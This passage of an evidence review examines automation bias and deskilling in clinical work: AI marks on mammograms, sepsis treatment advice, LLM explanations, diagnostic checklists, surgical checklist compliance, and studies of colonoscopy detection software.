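Another eye-tracking study, announced in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because drawing a radiologist's attention to the marked areas helps when the cancer is in one of them but may hurt when it is elsewhere.

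### How many cancers must the software flag?

A reading aid can therefore prevent some misses and cause others. Whether it reduces misses overall depends largely on how many cancers it flags. In the following example, the 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues, and the other figures are hypothetical.

| | Readers find, without the aid | Readers find, with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software flags | 80% | 95% |
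| Cancers it does not flag | 71% | 39% |

Let *s* be the share of all cancers that the software flags. The share that readers find is then:

- with the aid: 0.95*s* + 0.39(1 − *s*) = 0.39 + 0.56*s*
- without the aid: 0.80*s* + 0.71(1 − *s*) = 0.71 + 0.09*s*

The aid reduces total misses only if the first amount is larger than the second:

0.39 + 0.56*s* > 0.71 + 0.09*s*

0.47*s* > 0.32

*s* > 0.68

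The software raises detection by 15 percentage points when it flags a cancer and lowers it by 32 points when it does not. To improve detection overall, it therefore has to flag more than about 68% of cancers, or just over two for every one it misses.

Real software can fall on either side of this line, depending on the program and its settings. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study in which an AI system flagged 74.4% of cancers when only "elevated risk" counted as positive, and 94.0% when "intermediate risk" counted too. The next table applies the example to 1,000 cancers.

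| Share of cancers flagged | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 236 | 274 |
| 68% | 229 | 229 |
| 74.4% | 223 | 193 |
| 94% | 205 | 84 |

When the software flags 74.4% of cancers, readers miss 30 fewer cancers in total. They miss 112 fewer of the cancers it flags but 82 more of those it doesn't. Some women would get a negative result when a reader working without the software would have found their cancer.

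The 94% setting looks much better, but it would flag about 42% of all the women screened, compared with 14% at the stricter setting. With that many false alarms, readers would probably find fewer than 95% of the flagged cancers because of alert fatigue. Marks also take time to check. In the NHS experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

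The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If a missing mark lowered readers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points instead of 32, the software would need to flag only 40% of cancers. If the loss stayed at 32 points but a correct mark added only 5, it would need to flag 86%. The 32-point figure is weakly supported because it comes from ten readers and 14 specially chosen cancers. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was higher with AI-supported reading, which suggests that the gains can outweigh the losses in practice, although radiologists there first read the images without marks.

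Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss false marks, but without adding more marks. Lowering a program's threshold catches more cancers but also marks more areas, so achieving both aims requires a more accurate program. Similarly, withholding uncertain predictions means fewer marks, but readers may miss cancers if they take the absence of a mark as an all-clear.

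A program can also get worse after a hospital installs it. In an editorial on the NHS study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that an update to the software or the mammography machine can change the program's performance, and even experienced radiologists may not notice. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of images that represents its patients.

### When doctors improve on poor advice

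A doctor choosing a treatment can do more than accept or reject the software's suggestion. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that doctors sometimes turned a poor recommendation into a better plan.

The model advises on fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the treatments doctors had given, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

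The researchers then wrote up six complex cases and recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States. For each case, physicians chose from a list of 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the model's advice. Each physician received one type of advice and made one decision without advice.

| Advice | Best-rated plan if physicians had always followed the advice | Best-rated plan in practice |
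|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

No type of advice produced a statistically significant difference from no advice, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. They also did far better than they would have by following the recommendation every time.

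Physicians who saw the software's advice showed automation bias. They chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. But when it was poor, they seemed more likely to choose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further away. A few physicians reported that the advice had made them think again about the patient. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me".

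This strategy works only if the poor recommendation is close to a good one, as it often was in these six cases. Advice that was more fundamentally wrong could pull doctors further from the right treatment. The results also rely on experts' ratings rather than outcomes in real patients.

Sivaraman and colleagues expected the two kinds of list to leave physicians more freedom to reason for themselves, but some physicians found several conflicting options confusing. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

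### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to protect clinicians better against false marks than against findings the software misses. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

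The three least experienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked spots as certainly normal without the software, but only 23.3% with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% of the spots both times. The least experienced readers also gained the most from correct marks, and their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%.

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The form of the advice may explain why this result differs from Kim's. An expert can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, whereas a proposed BI-RADS category is harder to check. But the studies also differed in other ways, and each of Kim's groups had only three readers.

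When the software marks nothing, even an expert has no particular spot to check. Many of Kim's readers assumed the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it left unmarked. Daily use can reinforce that trust. In the study that Imaging Technology News describes, 99.8% of the women below the elevated-risk threshold had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year. Most would have been cancer-free whatever the software showed, because few women have cancer at any one screening. But a radiologist who sees repeated correct all-clears gets little practice in questioning them.

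Some clinicians act on a false mark without believing it. Two of Kim's radiologists felt they would have to order a follow-up for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm, and more experience would not remove that pressure.

### Do explanations and warnings protect?

Showing clinicians the reasons for the software's output may not help them spot its errors. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the software reached it. A heat map, for example, colours the areas of an image that influenced the result. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, notes that a heat map shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed many wrong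 suggestions even though, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the display included a heat map.

Written reasoning has worked better, though perhaps not because it exposes errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three forms of advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 radiologists. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a larger gain than from a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses.

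The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. But when the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a plain answer (25% to 31%). Those shown the list followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. The experiment had only 20 cases, so each of these rates of following wrong advice is based on a handful of errors. Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer.

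A warning about a particular piece of advice may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

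The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were getting a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the natural ones themselves. A traffic light can only rate advice that the software has given, so it would not have helped the NHS readers with the cancers that the software did not mark.

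## Do checklists support judgement or replace it, and for whom?

A checklist sets out what clinicians should think about, and often in what order, but unlike software it cannot give wrong advice about a particular patient. There are two opposing views of how checklists affect clinicians' judgement.

On the first view, a checklist supports judgement because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A doctor who doesn't have to remember routine steps can give more thought to the hard part of the case. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that this may be especially useful for junior doctors, who are still learning other skills such as managing treatment. A checklist may also teach trainees to search completely, because they should eventually know the steps by heart after following them hundreds of times.

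The second view is that a checklist turns judgement into compliance. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that learners who rely on cues and set pathways do well with familiar prompts but worse when prompts are missing or misleading. They fear that this produces clinicians who struggle when a patient doesn't match the textbook. Their article is an opinion piece, mainly about AI, and gives no data on this point. The worry is older than current AI tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Physician performance unchanged with standardized protocols* quotes researchers who asked whether treatment protocols might create "a physician workforce unable to think beyond an algorithm".

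Little evidence so far suggests that checklists free up attention. In the 2013 experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, cardiology fellows rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale each time they checked an electrocardiogram (ECG). The average was 3.7 with the checklist and 3.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The checklist did not make the task noticeably easier or much harder.

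Kämmer's experiment with students in Berlin weakly supports the second view. A list of possible diagnoses partly changes the task from thinking of a diagnosis to choosing one. Students with no help were about 11 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, on a scale of 10 to 100. When the list contained the right diagnosis, the gap was only 3 points. The list may have made it harder for students to sense when they were wrong, but each student diagnosed only six patients and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

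### Do beginners gain more than experts?

*Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014) compared clinicians at three levels of experience. Each of the 44 participants read ten ECGs in their usual way, then saw each one again and checked their reading with a six-item checklist. An expert who did not know the participants' level counted every missed or incorrect diagnosis as an error.

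| Participants | Errors in the first reading of ten ECGs | Errors removed with the checklist | Share of errors removed | Time spent checking each ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 medical students | 32.4 | 2.6 | 8% | 80 seconds |
| 20 internal medicine residents | 30.5 | 1.6 | 5% | 57 seconds |
| 8 cardiology fellows | 16.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 20 seconds |

The researchers concluded that the beginners benefited most, and AHRQ cites the experiment as evidence that checklists help novices more than experts. But the differences in errors removed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), and eight fellows were too few to show whether the checklist helped them at all.

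Fellows with similar experience did much better in the 2013 experiment, where they removed 19% of their errors with a very similar checklist. They had made about as many errors per ECG before using it, so they did not simply have more to correct. They may have done better because they took longer, and experts may gain little from going through a checklist quickly. The 2013 fellows spent 63 seconds checking each ECG, about three times as long as the fellows in the later experiment.

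The other ECG experiments do not settle the question. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in how much checklists helped people at different levels of training, though they thought novices might benefit.

Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, tested experienced doctors who were not heart specialists. They randomly assigned 31 Spanish primary care paediatricians to read ten children's ECGs with or without a checklist of ten findings linked to sudden cardiac death. Sensitivity for the dangerous ECGs was 72.5% with the checklist and 79.2% without it, and specificity was 83.3% with it and 79.7% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

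Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the reader lacks specialist knowledge. A prompt to look for an abnormal Q wave helps only someone who can recognise one. If so, checklists may most help people who know what each item means but do not yet look for it reliably, which would include many trainees but not complete beginners.

Experts and beginners may also need a checklist for different reasons. According to earlier research cited by Sibbald and colleagues, experts are more likely to overlook information and beginners to form the wrong hypothesis. A checklist could remind the expert of a neglected part of the tracing and steer the beginner away from irrelevant details.

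### Do checklists help more in hard cases?

A checklist may help more in hard cases because there are more errors to correct. Shimizu's experiment with medical students fits this idea, since a list of diagnoses helped in difficult cases and lowered accuracy in easy ones. But Kämmer and colleagues found that the benefit of a complete list was not limited to difficult cases. Their cases ranged from pneumonia, which 91% of students diagnosed correctly, to a dangerous heart rhythm that only 28% recognised.

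A checklist's content may matter more than the difficulty of the case. In Costa-Orvay's experiment, the paediatricians correctly interpreted 91% of the normal ECGs but only 59% of those with a harmless abnormality. Their checklist covered signs of dangerous conditions, so it helped little with the harmless abnormalities they found hardest.

Even if checklists help more in hard cases, clinicians may not know when to use them. AHRQ points out that simple and complex cases are often difficult to tell apart in practice. A misleading case can look easy, and a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no obvious reason to use a checklist. The fellows in the 2013 experiment said they used a checklist-like approach for about two-thirds of ECGs in their normal work, but the researchers did not find out how they chose which ones.

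### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps a beginner can hinder an expert. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a study of people reading Shakespeare. Beginners learned more when the text came with line-by-line explanations in modern English, but experts did better with the original text alone. A meta-analysis described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* covers 60 studies of the effect, with almost 6,000 participants.

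The usual explanation is that experts already have an organised way to handle the task. Sibbald and colleagues describe how experienced doctors build "illness scripts", mental templates from past cases that reduce many details to the few that matter. An outside guide makes the expert process information they don't need and combine it with their own routine.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has an ECG that shows a heart attack. An experienced cardiologist may see at a glance that part of the tracing, the ST segment, is raised in the leads that view the lower surface of the heart. She then looks at the leads on the opposite side, where she expects it to be lowered. With the checklist from the 2013 experiment, she would have to keep her first idea in mind while she calculated the heart rate, scanned the whole strip for the rhythm and considered each chamber of the heart, before reaching the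 ST segment at the fourth item. A student who sees only a series of waves has no such routine to interrupt, so the checklist's five steps give the student a place to start.

Sibbald and colleagues expected this effect in the fellows, predicting more errors and greater mental effort. Neither appeared in the last part of their experiment, when the fellows read six new ECGs knowing from the start that they had to use the checklist. The fellows made 1.08 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 when they read in their usual way and 1.21 when they checked an earlier reading with the checklist.

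This does not prove that checklists never disrupt experts. The fellows always did this part last, so they had already practised with the checklist. The checklist also contained familiar items, and many of the fellows already worked in a similar way. One that clashed with their routine might have been more disruptive. That could explain why Berbaum's chest X-ray readers detected fewer abnormalities with a formal checklist than earlier readers who had described their own search.

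### Checking afterwards or following a list from the start

The expertise reversal effect is the main argument for using a checklist after a first judgement. A cardiologist can then read the ECG by recognising patterns and use the checklist to look for anything she has missed. If she follows the checklist from the start, it directs her search, and she may have less chance to recognise the pattern as a whole.

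Beginners have fewer patterns to recognise, but whether they make a judgement before or after using the checklist may still affect what they learn. Sibbald and colleagues cite two studies in which novices learned better when encouraged to combine pattern recognition with careful analysis. A student who only works through a list might therefore be slower to learn to recognise a heart attack at a glance. Making a judgement before checking would give the student practice in both pattern recognition and analysis.

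Sibbald and colleagues argue that timing is the main reason their checklists helped and Berbaum's did not. Costa-Orvay's result is consistent with this, since those paediatricians also had the checklist from the start. But the studies also differed in image type, checklist and readers. The 2013 experiment included both timings, and using the checklist from the start did no visible harm.

Checking afterwards has weaknesses too. A doctor may defend the first answer instead of testing it, and in the 2019 experiment doctors revised few of their readings. The doctor also needs to be able to look again, as the heart simulator experiment showed.

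If checklists worked mainly by correcting hasty pattern recognition, they should help most when the first reading was quick and intuitive. Sibbald and colleagues tested this in 2014 by asking participants how they had read each ECG. The checklist removed 7% of errors when participants had recognised the pattern immediately and 4% when they had analysed every part, but this difference could be due to chance. The checklist may help because it sends readers back to parts of the tracing they had missed or misread, however they reached their first answer.

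### Ventilation protocols and trainees' knowledge

These experiments measured performance while clinicians had the checklist. Prasad, Christie and colleagues (2011) examined whether years of working with standard instructions, or protocols, weaken knowledge among doctors training in American intensive care units. Many units have protocols for setting ventilators (breathing machines) safely, adjusting sedation and deciding when a patient may be ready to breathe alone.

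The researchers asked 129 training programmes which of these three kinds of protocol they had, and 90 replied. They then looked up how trainees from 88 of the programmes had answered the ventilator questions in a national certification exam in 2008 and 2009. Of the 553 trainees, 304 came from programmes where at least two of the protocols had been in place for three years or more, and the other 249 came from programmes with one or none.

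Both groups averaged 497 on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. After adjustment for the trainees' background and earlier exam results, trainees from programmes with more protocols scored about 5 points lower (95% confidence interval 21 points lower to 10 points higher). The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 25 points would matter, so the result is good evidence against a large loss of exam knowledge.

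This finding is much weaker evidence about skill at the bedside. Diringer and Yende (2012), in *Protocol-directed care in the ICU*, point out that the survey recorded whether a unit had a protocol, but not whether staff followed it. If staff often ignored the protocols, the two groups may have had much the same training. The exam also tested knowledge that trainees could have learned from books. The lead researcher of a later study told the American Thoracic Society that multiple-choice exams do not predict whether trainees can apply their knowledge at the bedside.

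If protocols do any harm, they may harm practical skill most. HealthExec quotes Prasad as saying that nurses, respiratory therapists or both run most of the protocols. A trainee in such a unit might know the rules for taking a patient off a ventilator but have little practice in deciding when to do it. Diringer and Yende suggest that teachers should ask trainees why a patient failed a breathing test and what might help, instead of just noting the failure. Trainees would then do some of the reasoning while the unit kept the protocol.

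Prasad and colleagues did not test how trainees managed after a protocol was taken away. A trainee could answer exam questions well and still struggle in a hospital that has no protocol, or with a patient whom the protocol doesn't fit. Very little evidence shows how clinicians manage without checklists or protocols they have been using, so the long-term effect of these aids on skill remains largely unknown.

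### Ticking the box without doing the check

A checklist cannot support judgement if staff tick items without carrying them out. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a Copenhagen operating theatre fitted with cameras and microphones. The hospital used its own 28-item version of the checklist. They watched recordings of 45 gynaecological operations and compared them with the patients' electronic records.

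According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items. On the recordings, the researchers saw and heard only 47%.

| Item | Completed according to the record | Completed on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Introduce the team | 96% | 7% |
| Decide whether antibiotics are needed | 69% | 11% |
| Check the device that measures oxygen in the blood | 80% | 2% |

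The gap exaggerates how many checks staff skipped. Møller and colleagues treated an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time, because the checklist is meant to share information with the whole team. Staff did check the oxygen monitor, for example, but rarely said so. Staff also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon finished closing the wound, which may be too early to show that nothing has been left inside.

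Silent or early checks cannot explain every mismatch between the records and what happened, though. Team introductions are hard to do silently. The team also skipped the final part of the checklist in nine operations, but only three records left it out, so at least six records described a check that never took place.

How the hospital organised the checklist may have contributed. The list appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse had to tick every item, but a surgeon usually led the spoken check before the first cut. On average, about a quarter of the people in the room were busy with something else during the checks.

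One operating theatre cannot show how common this is elsewhere, but staff in other hospitals describe something similar. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, an interview study, most participants said teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently. Several said staff had marked it as complete when it was not.

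Ticking a box for a check that wasn't done can do more harm than leaving it blank, because colleagues may rely on the tick. It can also make the checklist look ineffective. Hospitals in the Ontario study reported using the surgical checklist in 98% of operations, but many of those checks may have been incomplete.

### Are checklists a smaller threat to skill than software?

People tend to lose skills they stop using, and a checklist usually leaves the clinician more to do than software does. An endoscopist can let detection software do part of the search and wait for a box to appear, whereas a doctor using an ECG checklist still has to find the waves, measure the intervals and decide what they mean. In the eye-tracking experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, residents looked at more of the tracing when they checked it with the list, so if anything the list gave them extra practice.

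This argument is strongest for checklists that tell clinicians where to look. A list of possible diagnoses takes over some of the work of remembering them, so a doctor who always uses one might become worse at thinking of diagnoses alone. A protocol that nurses carry out can take the decision away from the trainee almost entirely. A doctor who ticks the boxes without doing the checks gets no practice.

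Researchers have hardly tested the comparison directly. In the 2013 experiment, Sibbald and colleagues put the checklist last because they feared that fellows who had seen it would keep using it from memory. That would have suggested that the checklist teaches a complete search, but with that order they could not measure this effect.

In the eye-tracking experiment, the residents checked with and without the list in random order, so many of them must have used it shortly before a check without it. They still corrected far fewer errors without the list, which suggests that a few uses did not teach them to check as well on their own. The experiment cannot show whether months of use would strengthen or weaken that skill.

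## Do experienced clinicians detect less once the software is switched off?

In the Polish study that Sánchez identified, endoscopists working unaided found fewer adenomas after their centres introduced CADe. Studies in Japan and Norway also measured unaided detection after exposure to CADe, and neither found a decline. All three studies were of colonoscopy, so the question remains open for radiologists, cardiologists and general physicians.

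### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had joined a trial of CADe for bowel cancer screening. The centres installed the software in late November and December 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The same schedule applied to patients who came for reasons other than screening, such as symptoms or follow-up, and the study used their records.

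The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the software was installed with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation so that the endoscopists could get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

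| | Before installation | After installation, AI off | After installation, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | – |

The ADR without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the software caused the whole fall, in about one in 17 unaided colonoscopies the endoscopist found no adenoma but would earlier have found at least one.

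### Could something else have changed?

The study had no comparison group of centres that worked without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the ADR. Detection rates can change a good deal without any software. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month test of CADe at one of Stanford's endoscopy units, with five other units as controls. The ADR at the control units, which had no CADe, fell from 40.7% to 35.8%. With about 550 colonoscopies in each period, that drop could be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the Polish one.

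On 1 January 2022 Poland's national screening programme suspended its colonoscopies, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was installed to 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may have affected their results. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The study had no withdrawal times, so it can't show whether the endoscopists spent less time looking. But their total workload probably rose by less than these figures suggest, because the screening colonoscopies had stopped.

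The known differences between the patients do not explain the fall. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower the ADR, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Both effects are small. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger patients, so even a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the ADR by only about two points. Adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. When the researchers grouped patients by the reason for their colonoscopy, the ADR fell in all five groups, although no single fall was statistically significant.

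Adjustment can only correct for recorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some hidden differences between the two groups probably remain. Zhou also finds it unclear whether every patient in the later AI-off group was in it because of the trial's schedule.

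Budzyń and colleagues answer part of this criticism by pointing to the short period they studied. Endoscopists with decades of experience are unlikely to get much better or worse within a few months for ordinary reasons. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out a change in the patients or in the time spent on each one.

### Fewer adenomas, but just as many advanced ones

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that some critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The total number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071).

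The objection is weaker than it looks, because large growths are easier to see and an endoscopist who had become a little less watchful would probably miss small adenomas first. In an interview for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique gives this as the reason that cancer detection did not fall. The study was also too small to settle whether detection of advanced adenomas changed. It recorded about 49 before installation and 41 after, and the confidence interval includes a change of 0.03 per colonoscopy in either direction, about half the starting rate.

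The result for advanced adenomas limits how much the fall could harm patients. If endoscopists missed only small adenomas, many of which would never become cancers, the harm would be much smaller than a one-fifth drop in the ADR suggests. But the ADR in this study did not count sessile serrated lesions. In a published exchange about the study, two Israeli gastroenterologists suggested that unaided endoscopists might miss more of these too, and Budzyń's group agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions.

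### Did the best endoscopists lose the most?

Siddique also says the fall was greatest among the best performers. The figures for the four centres seem to support this. The rates after installation in the table below come from subtracting the paper's earlier counts from its totals.

| Centre | ADR before installation | ADR after installation, AI off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
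| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

The higher a centre's starting rate, the more its rate fell. Endoscopists at the weaker centres may have had less skill to lose. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. With only about 200 colonoscopies per centre before installation, a centre could easily have had a high rate that autumn by chance, and its rate would then have dropped even without the software.

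The same problem affects the comparison between male and female endoscopists. The ADR of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and that of the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women started higher and both groups ended at the same level. Regression to the mean can explain why some groups fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers included all four centres and did not select them for their high rates that autumn.

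Results for individual endoscopists are even less reliable. ADR fell for most of them after installation and rose for four, but some did very few colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any individual endoscopist.

### A loss of skill or a shift of attention?

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it differently. They argue that when software reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist using CADe, for example, might watch less closely for polyps but take more care to expose hidden areas of bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians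 need when the software is absent or wrong.

In the Polish study, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 25.3% with AI on, compared with 28.4% for the same endoscopists before they had the software, although this difference could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had made good use of the attention the software freed, the rate should have risen. A change in the patients could have hidden an improvement.

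In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials to determine whether the effect is real. Many of the headlines and commentaries on the study were less cautious.

### Did the same effect inflate the earlier trials?

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that most of the evidence for CADe could overstate its benefit. In a typical trial, the same endoscopists examine some patients with the software and others without it, and researchers treat the unaided colonoscopies as normal care. But if working with CADe makes endoscopists less effective without it, they would detect less in the unaided colonoscopies than they did before the trial, and part of the software's apparent advantage would come from that decline.

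Their own figures show how this could happen. A trial run only in the months after installation would find an ADR of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the earlier rate was 28.4%, 3.1 points higher than the rate with AI. The 2.9-point gain is small enough to be due to chance, however, and the comparison with the earlier rate assumes that the patients had stayed much the same.

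Zhou objects that applying the argument to earlier trials requires checking each trial's design, including whether the endoscopists in its control group had used the software. The Veterans Health Administration (VA) study is a good test because its control facilities did not have the device, so using it could not have lowered their endoscopists' detection rates.

Dominitz and colleagues found that the ADR rose by about 4 percentage points at facilities equipped with CADe and fell slightly at control facilities. If CADe had merely made up for a loss of skill it had caused, the ADR at the equipped facilities should have stayed close to its old level. The equipped facilities' results also included any colonoscopies that endoscopists did with the software switched off, so a loss of skill in those cases would have reduced the gain.

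A weakened control group therefore cannot explain all of CADe's benefit. It could still explain part of the benefit in earlier trials, where the average gain was 8 points, compared with 4.9 at the VA. But the VA endoscopists started from a much higher ADR and did not have to use the device, and either difference might also explain the smaller gain.

The VA study does not show whether its endoscopists lost any unaided skill, because it did not separately measure colonoscopies done with the software off. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that this is still an open question, and compared the devices to blind-spot warnings in cars, which drivers may come to depend on. In the VA's survey, a quarter of endoscopists worried about relying on the software too much.

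### Three years with and without CADe in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, a hospital in Yokohama had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, and endoscopists worked both with and without it. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and it excluded colonoscopies by novices.

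The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to the same number examined without it, based on age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and how well the bowel had been cleaned. The ADR was 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it, but the main question was how unaided detection changed over the three years.

To answer it, they used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) analysis, which keeps a running score of successes and failures. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the target ADR is 25%. Each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma lowers the score by 0.75, and each one that finds none raises it by 0.25. Over *n* colonoscopies, the score changes by:

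*n* × (0.25 − ADR)

An endoscopist who finds adenomas in exactly 25% of patients ends with a score of zero. After 100 colonoscopies, one with an ADR of 35% has a score of −10 and one with an ADR of 19% has a score of +6. The line on the chart falls while the endoscopist's detection rate is above the 25% target and rises when it drops below. A score below the chart's lower limit shows acceptable performance, a score above the upper limit shows unacceptable performance, and anything in between is inconclusive.

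*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report on the same study, found no decline among either high or low detectors. High detectors were endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% before the hospital introduced CADe, and low detectors were those whose ADR had been lower. The researchers tested the scores in blocks of 50 unaided colonoscopies. The high detectors' line went below the acceptable limit, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. The low detectors' line stayed between the limits and showed no significant change.

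### Why high and low detectors differed

The researchers suggest that high detectors may have learned from the software and kept the skill when working without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, adds that high detectors may be more vigilant and pay more attention to detail, which would help them learn from what the software marks. Low detectors might need feedback from a teacher as well.

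The way the researchers formed the two groups could be a simpler explanation for much of the difference between their lines. The high detectors were already finding adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients, so they would tend to do well against a fixed standard even if they learned nothing. The low detectors started below that level and would tend to do less well.

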